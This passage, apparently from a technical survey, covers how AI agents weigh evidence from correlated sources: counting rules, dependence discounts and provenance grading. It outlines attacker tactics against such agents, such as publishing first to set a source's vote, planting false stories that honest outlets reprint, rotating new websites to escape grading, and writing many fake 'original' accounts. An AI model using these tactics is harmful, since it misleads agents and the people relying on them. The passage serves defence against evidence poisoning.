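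Simple counts have another weakness, which *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) calls "count-scale drift". Suppose a claim has a 20% prior probability, and each source would support it 90% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. If two out of three sources support it, the posterior is about 39%. If two out of six do, it is about 0.1%, because four sources had the chance to support the claim and didn't. A rule that requires two supporting sources treats these cases the same. The problem arises only when the system checks every source for the claim, because a page that a search never returned is not evidence against it.

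Counting each source once requires a reliable record of which reports belong together. The agent will be too confident if the record misses a copy, and too doubtful if it groups reports that contain new information or merges separate sources. Accuracy also depends on how the agent chooses each source's single vote. Before asking any model, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* calculated how far different rules would be from the exact posterior in its cases. The results below are converted to typical errors in percentage points.

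| Dependence | Count every report | Use each source's earliest report | Use the majority of each source's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

At every level, taking the majority of a source's reports is at least as good as taking the earliest one. When the reports split two to one, the earliest is in the minority a third of the time. Using the earliest report also lets whoever publishes first decide the source's vote, and an attacker may be able to publish first.

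Discounting by dependence lies between these extremes. Wu groups sources that share an author or an earlier document, then divides each group's combined log odds by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of sources in the group. This is Clemen and Winkler's formula again, used as an approximation. The method requires both the groups and an estimate of ρ, which Wu proposes fitting to past cases with known answers. An estimate that is too low makes the agent overconfident, and one that is too high makes it discard good evidence. Wu has not yet tested the discount in a working system.

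An attacker can make the correlation estimate wrong. In the bridge example, a correlation of 0.6 might be accurate for honest newspapers, which sometimes check a story before printing it. If the attacker falsifies the story and nobody checks it, all four reprints are wrong together, but the formula still counts them as 1.43 votes. When the correlation is unknown, engineers who combine sensor readings can use covariance intersection, which is safe for any correlation. For equally precise readings, this amounts to counting them once.

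The fourth approach is to weigh each report by its provenance, the record of where it came from and who handled it. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts a method that Muslim scholars developed to judge sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. Each saying came with a chain of the people who had passed it on, and the scholars graded each person for honesty and accuracy. In Raja's version, the links in the chain are websites, programs and models. A claim gets the grade of its weakest link, a gap in the chain lowers the grade, and a second, independent chain can raise it. The system checks the content separately, because a reliable chain can still carry a false claim.

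This requires more information than the other three, because it needs a complete history of every claim and a track record for everyone who handled it. In a test on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, the system graded links by their past errors and set aside every claim that had passed through a link it graded unacceptable. It graded three of the four links correctly. The fourth had the highest error rate but appeared too rarely in the data to be graded. An attacker who uses a new website for each false story would escape grading for the same reason.

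The system was also extremely cautious. With the content checker Raja used, it could answer at most 4.8% of the claims. A system that requires a good record for everything will reject many true claims because nobody kept records for them.

### What provenance can and cannot establish

If every document came with a cryptographically signed history that nobody could forge, an agent could establish that one report derives entirely from another it has already read. It could then safely give the new report no weight, provided the writer added no information. Bara points out that knowing that reports share a source still doesn't determine how much to discount them. Two studies of the same document may report different facts from it, and the agent can't tell from the history alone how strongly their errors correlate.

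Sources with separate histories aren't necessarily independent. Two surveys may use different datasets drawn from the same unrepresentative population, and two sensors may suffer from the same interference. Two models may have learned the same misprint in training, and a list of the documents they retrieved wouldn't show it. So an agent can use provenance to find reasons to discount agreement, but not to confirm that agreement deserves full weight.

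Evidence with an authentic history can still be false. The false bitcoin prices at Ostium had valid signatures. An attacker can also create many original documents instead of many copies. If someone invents an event and writes ten separate accounts of it, the record for each account accurately shows no earlier document. Bara notes that preventing this requires limiting who can create original evidence, such as through identity checks or trusted hardware, which brings back Douceur's problem of certifying identities.

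Most source histories will also depend partly on what people choose to declare. If independent reports get more weight, anyone who copies a report has a reason to hide the copying. An attacker may also have a reason to claim a false connection between two honest sources, since the agent would then give them too little weight. Bara leaves open how to reward people for declaring their sources truthfully.

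Honest people may also have reasons to keep their sources secret. A journalist might want to show that two reports came from different informants without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptographic proofs could let someone show that two lists of sources don't overlap without revealing the lists, but has not built such a system.
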